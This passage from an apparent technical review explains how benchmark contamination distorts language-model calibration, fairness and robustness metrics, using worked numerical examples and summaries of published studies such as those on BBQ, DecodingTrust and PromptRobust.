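A leak could also raise confidence without improving accuracy, for instance if the training data contained the questions but not their solutions. If the well-calibrated model assigned 100% confidence to its answers on the 300 leaked questions but still got only 60% of them right, its ECE would be 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. This matches the ECE when accuracy rose and confidence didn't, but here the model is overconfident.

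### Selective accuracy

The other calibration metric in Chang and colleagues' survey is the area under the selective accuracy curve. The evaluator ranks the answers by confidence and keeps only the most confident ones. The curve shows accuracy at every coverage, the share of answers kept, from 0 to 100%, and the area under it is the average of those accuracies. Confidence affects the result only through the ranking, so a model whose confidence is far too high throughout can still score well.

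In the running example without a leak, the model is equally confident about every question, so the order is random. Its accuracy is 60% at any coverage and the area is 0.60. Now suppose that the leaked questions move to the top of the ranking and the rest stay in random order. Accuracy is 100% up to a coverage of 0.3. At a higher coverage c, it is

accuracy at coverage c = (0.3 + 0.6 × (c − 0.3)) / c = 0.6 + 0.12/c

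The area is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.12 × ln(1/0.3), or about 0.86. If the leak had corrected the same answers without affecting the ranking, the area would be 0.72. So 12 points of the 26-point rise come from higher accuracy and 14 from the change in ranking.

Contamination affects selective accuracy more predictably than it affects ECE. If the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same, turning wrong answers into right ones can only increase the area under the accuracy-coverage curve. The area could shrink only if contamination also made the ranking worse.

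The metric matters to organizations that let a model answer the questions it is most confident about and pass the rest to people. On the contaminated benchmark, the most confident 30% of the answers are all correct. On new questions, the same policy would be 60% accurate.

### Calibration on training data

The running example assumes a particular response to the leak. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, studied how the confidence of neural networks actually behaves on training data, though they used image classifiers. They divide calibration error on new data into two parts:

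ECE on new data ≤ ECE on training data + |ECE on new data − ECE on training data|

The second part is the calibration generalization gap. In experiments by Carrell and colleagues, ECE on the training data was close to zero for a wide range of networks, even those that misclassified many training images. The calibration generalization gap was no larger than the ordinary generalization gap, the difference between the error rates on new and training data. Both findings are empirical, and the researchers note that neither holds universally.

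One network trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 images of cars and trucks. Early in training, its ECE was below 0.05 on both the training images and new ones, although it misclassified more than 20% of the new ones. As it fitted the training images more closely, its error rate and ECE on them fell towards zero, and it became very confident about most images. Its ECE on new images rose until it was close to its error rate on them, as expected, because a network that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate.

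A leaked test is training data, so an evaluator who measures ECE on it may be measuring the training ECE, which stays near zero. If the whole test leaked, the model could look almost perfectly calibrated but still be badly overconfident on new questions. In the running example, the error rate is 0% on the leaked questions and 40% on the unseen ones, so by Carrell and colleagues' second finding, the ECE on the unseen questions could be as high as 0.40.

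It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. The image classifiers were trained directly on the task and saw each image many times, whereas a language model may see a leaked question only once, in a different format from the test. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect good calibration after pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, which reward a model for assigning high probability to the training text. The theory doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, and it predicts that step-by-step reasoning before answering can break the mechanism that produces this calibration.

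Later training also changes calibration a great deal. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models on MMLU before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. When they measured confidence by token probabilities, instruction tuning raised ECE by 0.13 on average, and using the chat format added almost 0.03. The chat version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.42. These models have probably seen many MMLU questions, so exposure doesn't seem to guarantee a low ECE.

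Futami and Fujisawa proved a limit on the same gap for classifiers with two classes. They imagine the data in pairs, with a coin toss deciding which example of each pair goes into the training set. The limit depends on how much the difference in ECE between the two halves reveals about the coin tosses:

average gap between ECE on new and training data ≤ √(8 × (information revealed + number of bins × ln 2) / number of training examples)

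If the difference reveals nothing, the model is equally well calibrated on new data and training data, apart from chance. With ten bins and 10,000 training examples, the limit is then about 0.07. Memorization can increase the information revealed, which raises the limit. In the extreme case, the limit is above 2, which is uninformative because ECE can't exceed 1. Even with no information revealed, the limit for 300 examples is 0.43. An evaluator whose model generalizes well can therefore take reassurance from the theorem, but can't use it to estimate how much a leak distorts ECE.

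### Calibration on new questions after heavy memorization

*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how prolonged fine-tuning affects calibration on questions outside the training set. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and compared the model after three and ten passes through the data. Accuracy on GSM8K barely changed, from 75.6% to 76.4%, but the model assigned much lower probability to the reference solutions after ten passes. They call this state over-memorization.

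ECE on GSM8K was 0.145 for the normal model and 0.204 for the over-memorized one, which gave most of its answers with confidence above 0.9. This is likely because fine-tuning makes one solution to each problem more probable and every alternative less probable, including valid ones. After many repetitions, the model assigns high probability to one continuation, even on a new problem where it may be wrong.

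The experiment's training problems were derived from GSM8K and MATH, so they resembled the test, but the experiment treated GSM8K's test set as unseen and did not deliberately leak it. Confidence was the average probability of all the tokens in a response, which measures how predictable the wording is as much as how likely the answer is to be right. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that memorization can harm calibration on new questions while accuracy stays level.

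This could make a contaminated benchmark especially misleading. Suppose 30% of the test leaked, the model was perfectly calibrated on those items, and its ECE on the rest rose from 0.145 to 0.204. The benchmark's overall ECE would be at most 0.7 × 0.204 = 0.143, so an evaluator would see almost no change even though the model had become clearly more overconfident on new questions. This example applies a measured rise in ECE to a hypothetical leak.

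Besides repetition, fine-tuning on questions that a model can already answer can cause overconfidence. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted the training questions of OpenBookQA, a science benchmark, into known and unknown by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets that ranged from entirely unknown to entirely known questions. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions grew, on OpenBookQA and on two other benchmarks. Replacing just a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to worsen it.

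On known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept rising. On unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. The model trained on known questions ended with average confidence above 85% on both its right and wrong answers. Its confidence was therefore less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, which would also hurt selective accuracy.

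If a test item that a model memorized in pretraining appears again in fine-tuning, it could act as known data and raise the model's confidence without improving its accuracy. Some of that confidence might carry over to new questions. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and a model can answer a question correctly without having seen it before. Their results also don't support simply deleting known questions from the training data, because removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one benchmark and worsened it on another.

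### Overconfidence without signs of recall

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a test for which they could calculate the correct confidence. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age and guesses the age at which the person will die. It also states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability, so the score doesn't depend on luck with individual cases.

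Across the 11 models, overconfidence was greatest on the hardest questions. When guesses had to be within one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. When guesses had to be within 20 years, the models were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the actual probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Chat models had an average ECE of 0.150, compared with 0.037 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

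The life tables are public, so the models may have memorized them. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check whether the reasoning in each of 8,261 responses used specific values from the tables. It found no evidence of this in 4,188 responses, weak evidence in 2,225 and strong evidence in 1,846. The share of responses with strong evidence ranged from 0% for Claude Haiku 3 and GPT-4o to more than 70% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

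In the 4,188 responses with no evidence of recall, the chat models were still overconfident, with an average confidence of 67.6% and an average score of 55.8%. The reasoning models' average confidence (47.2%) nearly matched their average score (46.5%). ECE rose for some individual models and fell for others.

| Model | Responses without signs of recall | ECE, all responses | ECE, no signs of recall | Score, all responses | Score, no signs of recall |
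|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 731 | 0.267 | 0.270 | 53.0% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | 706 | 0.085 | 0.084 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 261 | 0.098 | 0.109 | 53.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 238 | 0.185 | 0.093 | 53.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-o3 | 36 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 54.2% | 42.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B scored 13 points higher on the remaining questions, so they were probably easier. Since overconfidence is lower on easier questions, difficulty rather than contamination could explain much of the large fall in its ECE. For GPT-o3, the remaining questions seem to have been harder, and there were only 36 of them. The test for recall also checks only what the models wrote, so it can miss cases where a model uses a memorized value without mentioning it.

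The results show that chat models' overconfidence doesn't come only from recalling the tables. Recall doesn't explain the reasoning models' good calibration either. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong signs of recall in only one response, yet its ECE was 0.040, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.025.

Michael and colleagues consider the answers to SciQ, a set of science questions, even more likely to have been in the training data. Most models were underconfident on SciQ. For example, GPT-o3 got 98.1% of the questions right with an average confidence of 82.7%. Contamination would produce this pattern if it raised accuracy more than stated confidence, but so would an easy test, and Michael and colleagues also found underconfidence on other easy questions.

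### Exposure, and the missing experiment

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) provides the closest comparison of seen and unseen material. It tested seven small models on whether sentences from medical abstracts described a cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Half the sentences were in The Pile, a public corpus that six of the models had trained on, and the other half dated from after 2024. Accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points between the two halves and was mostly close to chance.

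For several models, however, the spread of probabilities over the four options differed between old and new sentences. Exposure may have changed the models' confidence without helping them answer. But the seventh model, Qwen 7B, which hadn't been trained on The Pile, also showed a difference, so something else about the two sets may be responsible. The exposure was only to the source sentences, not to the questions or the correct labels. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues also report ECE for each model as a whole, not separately for old and new sentences.

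In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) argue more directly that memorization inflates confidence. They had four models write tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that the models thought they could solve. They then changed the terms and numbers, translated the instructions into another language and asked the models to attempt the new versions. The models declared between 46% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 79% (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) of the altered tasks infeasible.

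Kale and Nadadur attribute the change to memorized solutions, but they didn't check whether the original tasks were in the training data. Automatic rewriting may also have made some tasks incoherent, in which case rejecting them was reasonable. And because the study included only originals that had passed the model's own check, some altered versions would probably fail that check even without memorization. The experiment shows that the models' judgments of their own ability are unstable, but memorization is only one possible cause.

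A direct test would need the same questions with and without a leak. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses this design to measure accuracy. It contains 2,048 four-option programming and database tasks, in which the correct option depends on an invented fact that a model can learn only from the training data. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, exposing each copy to the facts for a different half of the tasks. Copies that had seen a task's fact were 3 to 11 points more accurate than copies that hadn't.

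Singh drew 16 answers per task from each copy, and the share of answers that agree could measure confidence. An evaluator could then calculate ECE on the same tasks with and without exposure, and also ask the models to state their confidence. But the unexposed copies can only guess, with an accuracy of about 25%, so the results might not apply to questions that a model can partly solve. The Hubble models would complement this design, because the questions leaked at random into their training data came from ordinary benchmarks.

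## What does contamination do to measures of fairness?

A leak can make a model look fairer or less fair than it is, depending on the metric and on which group's items leaked. Most of this follows from the metrics' formulas. The experimental evidence comes from image classifiers and other networks evaluated on their own training data, and from language models that learned to pass a fairness benchmark from one example. None of these studies planted test items for different groups in a language model's training data and then compared the groups on leaked and unseen items.

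### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Both metrics apply to yes-or-no predictions about people from two groups. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a set of trustworthiness tests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, uses them with the Adult dataset. The model reads a person's census record and predicts whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Demographic parity difference compares how often the model predicts a high income in each group:

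demographic parity difference = |share of men predicted to be high earners − share of women predicted to be high earners|

This metric ignores whether the predictions are right. Equalized odds difference takes their accuracy into account by using two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly predicts to be high earners.

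equalized odds difference = the larger of |TPR for men − TPR for women| and |FPR for men − FPR for women|

A model that has memorized every test label has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups. Its equalized odds difference is therefore zero, even if its error rates on new people would differ widely between the groups. Its predictions match the labels, so its demographic parity difference equals the difference between the groups' positive label rates in the test set. If 30% of the men and 10% of the women in the test set are labeled high earners, the demographic parity difference is 0.20.

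*DecodingTrust* includes versions of the Adult test in which the gap between the proportions of men and women labelled as high earners is 0, 0.5 or 1.0. A perfect memorizer would get the best possible parity difference on the first version and the worst possible one on the last, without changing its behaviour. Equalized odds cannot be calculated on the last version because every man is a high earner and no woman is, which leaves no high-earning women for whom to calculate a TPR.

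*When fairness metrics fail* (2024) points out that label rates often differ between groups in practice. When they do, memorization pushes equalized odds difference towards zero but parity difference towards a nonzero value.

### Partial leaks

Suppose a model identifies 80% of the high earners in the first group and 60% in the second. It misses 20% and 40% of them. If it recalls the label of every leaked item, and the leaked items are as hard as the rest, then in each group

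observed miss rate = (1 − share leaked) × miss rate on unseen items

The false positive rate shrinks by the same factor. This table assumes false positive rates of 0.30 and 0.20 without a leak. A minus sign means the second group has the higher rate.

| Leak | TPR, first and second group | TPR gap | FPR, first and second group | FPR gap | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
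| 30% of both groups | 0.86, 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.21, 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 60% of the first group only | 0.92, 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.12, 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 60% of the second group only | 0.80, 0.84 | −0.04 | 0.30, 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

If the same share of each group leaks, both gaps shrink by that share, so a 30% leak hides 30% of the unfairness. A leak in only the first group makes the model look less fair than it is. A leak in only the second group reverses the TPR gap, so the model seems slightly better at identifying high earners in that group than in the first. On new people, it would still miss the second group's high earners twice as often as the first group's. If exactly half of the second group had leaked, the TPR gap would have been zero.

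In the last row, the two parts of equalized odds also move in opposite directions. The leak removes most of the second group's false positives and none of the first group's, so the FPR gap grows from 0.10 to 0.22. The overall metric gets slightly worse, even though the TPR gap alone would suggest a large improvement.

For demographic parity, an even leak gives a weighted average like the one for accuracy:

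observed parity gap = share leaked × label-rate gap + (1 − share leaked) × parity gap on unseen items

The gaps in this calculation are signed, and the metric is the absolute value of the result. Suppose a model has a parity gap of 0.10 on unseen people, and 30% of the test set has leaked. If the groups have equal label rates, the observed gap is 0.07, which makes the model look fairer than it is on unseen people. If the label rates differ by 0.30 in the same direction as the model's gap, the observed gap rises to 0.16 and the model looks less fair.

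### Networks that look fair on their training data

Researchers who try to train fair networks have seen the same effect, because they often measure fairness on the training data. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They scored each network by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, and compared the scores for men and women.

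| Training method | Gap on training images | Gap on validation images | Gap on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| With a penalty for unequal odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |

On the training images, the ordinary network had an AUC of about 0.95 for both sexes, which left little room for a gap. On the validation images, which it had not trained on, the AUC fell to about 0.75 and the gap was more than three times as large. The penalty for unequal odds did not reduce this gap, because the network already looked fair on the training images and the penalty had almost nothing to correct.

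The much larger gaps on the test images deserve less weight because the test set has only 234 images, few enough for chance to produce gaps of this size. The validation set has about 45,000. The validation result supports the derivation, but it suggests that the hidden gap was small in absolute terms.

In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) call the result of zero training error an "illusion of fairness". They studied MinDiff, a training method that penalizes a network for missing more positive cases in one group than in the other. One of their tasks was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 6% of the blond people were men. Networks large enough to fit every training image had no gap between men and women on those images, which switched the penalty off. MinDiff made small networks fairer on new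 images but barely affected large ones. They add that the illusion applies to any metric based on errors but not to demographic parity, as the formulas also imply.

Demographic parity can still look better on training data than on new data, for other reasons. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) define the fairness generalization error as unfairness on new data minus unfairness on the training data. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, they compared ordinary training with three methods meant to make a network fairer between men and women. The error was positive for all four methods and largest when there was little training data. Some of the fairness methods increased it, sometimes doubling it.

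Laakom and colleagues also proved an upper limit on this error for demographic parity. The limit rises with the amount of information that the trained network retains about its training examples, and with an imbalance term:

imbalance term = 1/(people in first group + 2) + 1/(people in second group + 2)

For 1,000 people split evenly, this term is about 0.004. If 950 belong to one group and 50 to the other, it is about 0.020, so the limit is five times as high for the same amount of retained information. A leaked test with few people from one group could therefore give an especially misleading parity difference, though the theorem only limits the error and does not predict its size.

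These results, like those on the calibration of image classifiers, may not carry over to language models. The experiments on forgetting suggest that a language model would often retain too little of a leaked item for the leak to hide a gap.

### Did GPT-4 memorize the Adult dataset?

The Adult dataset has been public for decades, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could have seen the labels in *DecodingTrust*'s fairness test. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested whether both models had memorized this and other datasets. In one test, they showed the model the first rows of the data file and asked for the next ones. In another, they showed it rows from a random place in the file instead.

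Both models could continue the first rows of Adult, but they showed no sign of having memorized random rows. Four of five open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, gave the same result. Bordt and colleagues note that the first rows of popular datasets often appear in published programming notebooks, which would explain the difference. By contrast, both GPT models could reproduce random rows of the Titanic dataset, a list of the ship's passengers.

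The researchers then asked the models to predict the labels, first from the original data and then from versions with changes to details that didn't matter for the prediction, such as individual digits and names. ACS Income, a newer dataset that became available only in 2022, has the same kind of task as Adult.

| Dataset | GPT-4, original data | GPT-4, altered data |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96% | 82% |
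| Adult | 81% | 81% |
| ACS Income | 78% | 78% |

GPT-4's accuracy on Titanic fell 14 points when the rows no longer matched the ones it had memorized. Its accuracy on Adult did not fall, and was only 3 points higher than on ACS Income. A model that recalled Adult's labels would easily have beaten simple logistic regression, which was 86% accurate on that dataset.

An earlier paper with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), shows how easily one could mistake familiarity with Adult for memorization. GPT-3.5 generated rows in the style of Adult that matched a real row in 13.3 of 15 values on average, although none was an exact copy. But real rows match their closest neighbour in the dataset in 12.7 values on average, because many people in it have similar records.

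*DecodingTrust*'s results support the same conclusion. On the version with equal label rates, a model that recalled every label would have scored zero on both metrics, but GPT-4 had a parity difference of 0.21 and an equalized odds difference of 0.26 between men and women. With 32 labelled examples in the prompt, its accuracy was between 72% and 79%. Neither result rules out a leak of a few items, and a model may have memorized rows that these tests failed to extract. Still, recalled labels probably had little effect on the reported unfairness.

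General knowledge of the dataset could have had the opposite effect. Both GPT models had learned how Adult's features were distributed and related to one another. High incomes are more common among men in the full dataset, so a model that had learned this pattern would tend to predict high incomes for men even on a version with equal label rates for men and women. Exposure to the dataset could then increase the measured unfairness even if the model didn't recall any individual records. But the model could also have learned the pattern from other text, and these experiments can't separate the two sources.

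### Benchmarks that reward declining to guess

Fairness tests for chat models usually take a different form. According to *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), the standard one is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. In one item, a Hispanic truck driver and a Hispanic physics teacher, both women, are in line at a grocery store. The model must say which of them receives government benefits, and it can choose either woman or "Not enough information".

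In the ambiguous version, nothing else is known about the women, so the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. The disambiguated version adds that the truck driver paid with a card for food assistance, which makes her the correct answer. Questions also come in a negative form, such as who has trouble remembering things, and a non-negative form, such as who has a good memory. Using both forms helps distinguish a stereotype from a general preference for one of the two people.

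BBQ has a bias score for each type of context. The scores run from −1 to 1 and measure how far a model's answers lean towards stereotypes, with 0 as the fairest result. A model that had memorized the whole test would have perfect accuracy and no measured bias. It could answer the ambiguous half of each pair correctly without memorizing individual items, because the correct option there always means "unknown". *Beyond Bias Scores*, a 2025 study of small models, compares BBQ with two older stereotype tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which have no "unknown" option unless an evaluator adds one.

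BBQ is also repetitive. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) note in *ImplicitBBQ* that the benchmark's 58,000 items come from 325 templates, which is about 180 per template. If one item leaks, the model has seen a close equivalent of every other item from that template.

### One example is enough

Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, tested how little exposure to BBQ a model needs. They used reinforcement learning to train the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on a single BBQ item. Its accuracy on BBQ rose from 79.9% to 92.9%. Without this training, but with one example in the prompt, the base model reached 99.0%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which had far more training, scored 96.1%.

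The 92.9% comes from the best of eight training examples. The average was 91.8% and the lowest was 87.8%, so the choice of example mattered somewhat. Most of the gain came within the first few dozen training steps, and the gain persisted when Deng and colleagues shuffled the answer options.

The effect carried over to four other benchmarks. GenMO concerns gender and moral judgments, and WinoQueer concerns sexual orientation and gender identity.

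| Benchmark | Base model | Trained on one BBQ example (average of eight) | One BBQ example in the prompt | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 79.9% | 91.8% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 40.1% | 65.6% | 90.2% | 77.2% |
| GenMO | 40.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 98.1% |
| StereoSet | 27.6% | 39.8% | 78.3% | 56.7% |
| WinoQueer | 57.2% | 76.8% | 91.4% | 83.7% |

Recall of the leaked item can't explain these gains, because under the mixture formula one item in 58,000 can raise the score by at most 0.002 points. Deng and colleagues traced the improvement to the reasoning the model writes before its answer. After one example, the model checks whether the context gives evidence about a particular person, and answers that there isn't enough information if it finds none. The same check works for age, religion or any other category. The model has to apply the rule selectively to do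 well on both ambiguous and disambiguated items, since a model that always abstained would fail the disambiguated ones.

The gains for other model families are larger but harder to interpret. Training on one example raised BBQ accuracy from 0.0% to 97.8% for Mistral 7B and from 6.4% to 96.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random guessing among three options would give about 33%, so the base models must often have failed to produce an answer in the required format. Much of their gain probably came from learning that format. This explanation is weaker for Qwen 2.5, which scored 79.9% on BBQ, though its 27.6% on StereoSet suggests that format was a problem there too.

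The prompt result shows how easy the test is as much as it shows the danger of a leak. The model's weights didn't change, so the model must already have been able to recognize missing evidence and needed only a hint that doing so would raise its score. Evaluators routinely include worked examples in prompts, and nobody would normally call that contamination.

A similar experiment without any fairness items supports this reading. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 models on a single arithmetic problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate left out. The training signal came from a copy of the model prompted to abstain from unanswerable questions. After ten updates, Qwen3-4B correctly abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 47.0%, in tests that included history and graduate-level science. The gain disappeared when Li and Gu restored the missing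 rate to the training problem.

The habit also made the model decline to answer 3.2% of the questions that did have an answer, up from none. Li and Gu didn't test their models on BBQ. If the payphone problem raised BBQ scores as much as a BBQ item does, it would show that Deng and colleagues' result has little to do with exposure to the test.

Even so, the result implies that a handful of BBQ items leaked into a model's reinforcement-learning data may be enough to produce a near-perfect score, whereas leaked mathematics problems add little unless there are many of them. A single copy of an item in pretraining is a much weaker exposure, because the model sees it once instead of training on it for dozens of steps.

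Deng and colleagues conclude that solving such benchmarks doesn't make a model fair. Declining to guess about a stranger from their group membership is part of fairness, and a model that learned to do it everywhere would be fairer. But the benchmark covers only situations where the model can choose "Not enough information". It doesn't test whether a model rates identical job applications differently or gives one group worse advice.

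### Reworded fairness tests

If a good BBQ score depends on familiar wording, it should fall when the wording changes. Wagh and Srivastava (2025), in *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not*, had GPT-4.1 rewrite BBQ items to imply group membership instead of naming it. For example, "a gay man" became "Paul, who attended with his husband". They then compared GPT-4o's accuracy on BBQ and on the new version, ImplicitBBQ.

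| Category | Group named | Group implied | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 95.0% | 87.8% | −7.2 |
| Race or ethnicity | 96.8% | 90.7% | −6.1 |
| Race and economic status | 96.4% | 91.9% | −4.6 |
| Gender | 98.1% | 93.9% | −4.2 |
| Economic status | 88.8% | 90.2% | +1.4 |
| Religion | 86.9% | 89.3% | +2.4 |

Wagh and Srivastava argue that GPT-4o had learned to be cautious when group labels were explicit and lost that caution without them. This could explain the gains for religion and economic status if the labels had made the model too cautious in those categories. A simple leak of the original items would not explain the gains, because it should have favoured the original wording in every category.

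Some rewrites also changed the problem. In the new version of the item about government benefits, one woman wears a work uniform and has a cart full of essentials, while the other has textbooks and a reusable bag. These details are clues about income, so "Not enough information" is less clearly the right answer. Wagh and Srivastava suggest that gender-neutral names such as Taylor and Morgan may explain part of the drop for gender.

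The detailed results also cast doubt on stereotyping as the only cause. For sexual orientation, GPT-4o failed to abstain on 11% of the ambiguous items. Yet in 99.9% of the cases where it chose a person, the item called for a definite answer. If it had chosen a person on every ambiguous item it missed, that figure would have been about 90%, assuming equal numbers of ambiguous and clear items. Some responses may instead have matched none of the options.

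Vedula and colleagues independently built another test called ImplicitBBQ, which uses 60 cues that most human annotators linked to the same group, such as "prays namaz" for a Muslim. Across open models, bias on ambiguous items was more than six times as high with these cues as with explicit labels. A few examples in the prompt cut this bias by 79%, which fits Deng and colleagues' finding that a small hint has a large effect. Bias about caste remained four times as high as in any other category.

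Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FLEX*, kept the group labels and changed other parts of the prompt. Their 3,145 items come from BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. A third of the items assign the model a persona, a third add instructions that conflict with giving a neutral answer, and a third alter the text with typos, synonyms or paraphrases. (Jung and colleagues also report attack success rate, the subject of the next section.)

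The altered texts come closest to testing for memorized wording. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 65.4% on them, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 58.3% to 35.4%. Conflicting instructions cut Llama's accuracy from 73.4% to 19.5%, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 91%.

These drops overstate how fragile the scores are in ordinary use. Jung and colleagues kept only items that GPT-3.5 answered correctly in their original form, and paired each with an alteration that made GPT-3.5 fail at least three times out of five. Similar models will tend to fail on the same altered items. Besides changing the wording, some paraphrases pressure the model to guess by asking it to choose between the two people.

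None of these three tests can distinguish a leak from safety training that works only in familiar situations, because both would produce good scores on BBQ and worse scores on an altered version. A better check would use new, unpublished templates that are as hard as BBQ's and name groups as openly, similar to the matched test for GSM8K. A model that had memorized BBQ should score lower on the new templates than on BBQ, while a model with narrow safety training should score about the same on both.

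Even that comparison would need to keep the prompt format fixed, because the format can change a model's bias score. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 22 prompt formats. The formats differed only in how they listed the answer options and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. On BBQ's questions about sexual orientation, GLM 4.7 Flash's average bias score over five runs was −0.145 in one format and +0.005 in another.

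For a typical model and category, format explained 55% of the variation in bias scores on disambiguated items and 61% on ambiguous ones. The rest was mostly randomness between runs of the same format, so these percentages don't measure the effect of format relative to real differences between models. But the models' rankings changed with the format, often drastically. So a shift of 0.1 in a bias score after rewording is weak evidence of a leak unless the evaluator has averaged over several formats.

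## What does contamination do to attack success rate and other robustness scores?

Contamination can make a model look more fragile or more robust than it is, depending on whether the model still recalls a leaked answer after the question is altered. In safety tests, which count how many harmful requests a model complies with, training on the test prompts usually makes the model look safer. Researchers have measured the effect on robustness by deliberately training models on test data, mostly models that answer questions about images. The evidence on safety tests is weaker because it comes from comparing results on published prompts with results on new or reworded ones, usually without knowing which prompts the models had seen.

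### Attack success rate and performance drop rate

Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, define robustness as a model's ability to keep performing well and behaving as intended when its inputs, context or data vary. To measure it, an evaluator runs a test once in its original form and once with an alteration, such as typos or different wording. Researchers call any such alteration an attack, even if it only imitates the mistakes of ordinary users. The two usual metrics are attack success rate (ASR) and performance drop rate (PDR):

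ASR = correct answers that the attack turns wrong / answers that were correct before the attack

PDR = 1 − (score after the attack / score before the attack)

Chang and colleagues' survey prints the first formula with a separate division for each item. The divisor is 0 whenever the original answer was wrong, so the result is undefined for any model that makes a mistake. The version above counts the answers first and divides once.

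ASR and PDR are equal if the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Otherwise PDR is lower, because it subtracts these corrections and ASR ignores them. PDR can even be negative. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the metric, reported an average PDR of 8% for GPT-4 but slightly negative values on two of its 13 datasets. The average probably makes GPT-4 look more robust than it is, because the team developed its alterations against ChatGPT and reused them on GPT-4 to save money.

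Both metrics also depend on the score before the attack. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested models on SST-2, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative. An attack cut the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 96.8% to 82.0%, and of the smaller OPT-1.3B from 94.4% to 82.3%. The two models did almost equally well on the altered reviews, but Llama's ASR was 15.3% and OPT's was 12.9%, because Llama started with more correct answers. A leak that raises only the score before the attack would make a model look less robust in the same way.

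### The running example under attack

In the running example, the model answers 720 of 1,000 questions correctly, including all 300 leaked ones. Without the leak, it would answer 600 correctly. Suppose an attack flips 25% of the correct answers the model works out for itself, and never turns a wrong answer right. Without the leak, ASR and PDR would both be 25%.

Now suppose the attack rewords the questions so that the model no longer recognizes the 300 leaked ones and has to work them out. It could have solved 180 of them without having seen them before, and the attack flips a quarter of those, so 135 answers stay correct and 165 become wrong. The attack also flips 105 of the 420 correct answers to unseen questions. In total, 270 of 720 correct answers flip, so ASR and PDR are both 37.5%.

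If the model still recalls the answers after the questions are reworded, only the 105 answers to unseen questions flip, and both metrics fall to 14.6%. This table adds two cases.

| Case | Correct before | Correct after | ASR | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 600 | 450 | 25% | 25% |
| Leak, and rewording breaks recall | 720 | 450 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Leak, and recall survives | 720 | 615 | 14.6% | 14.6% |
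| Leak, and the attack changes the right answer but the model gives the old one | 720 | 315 | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Only the altered versions of 300 questions leaked | 600 | 615 | 17.5% | −2.5% |

In the last case, the model has memorized answers to the altered questions but not to the originals, so it seems to do better under attack than without one. A new attack of the same strength would still flip 25% of its correct answers. This could happen with any robustness benchmark that reuses a fixed set of altered prompts. *PromptRobust*, for example, has 4,788 of them.

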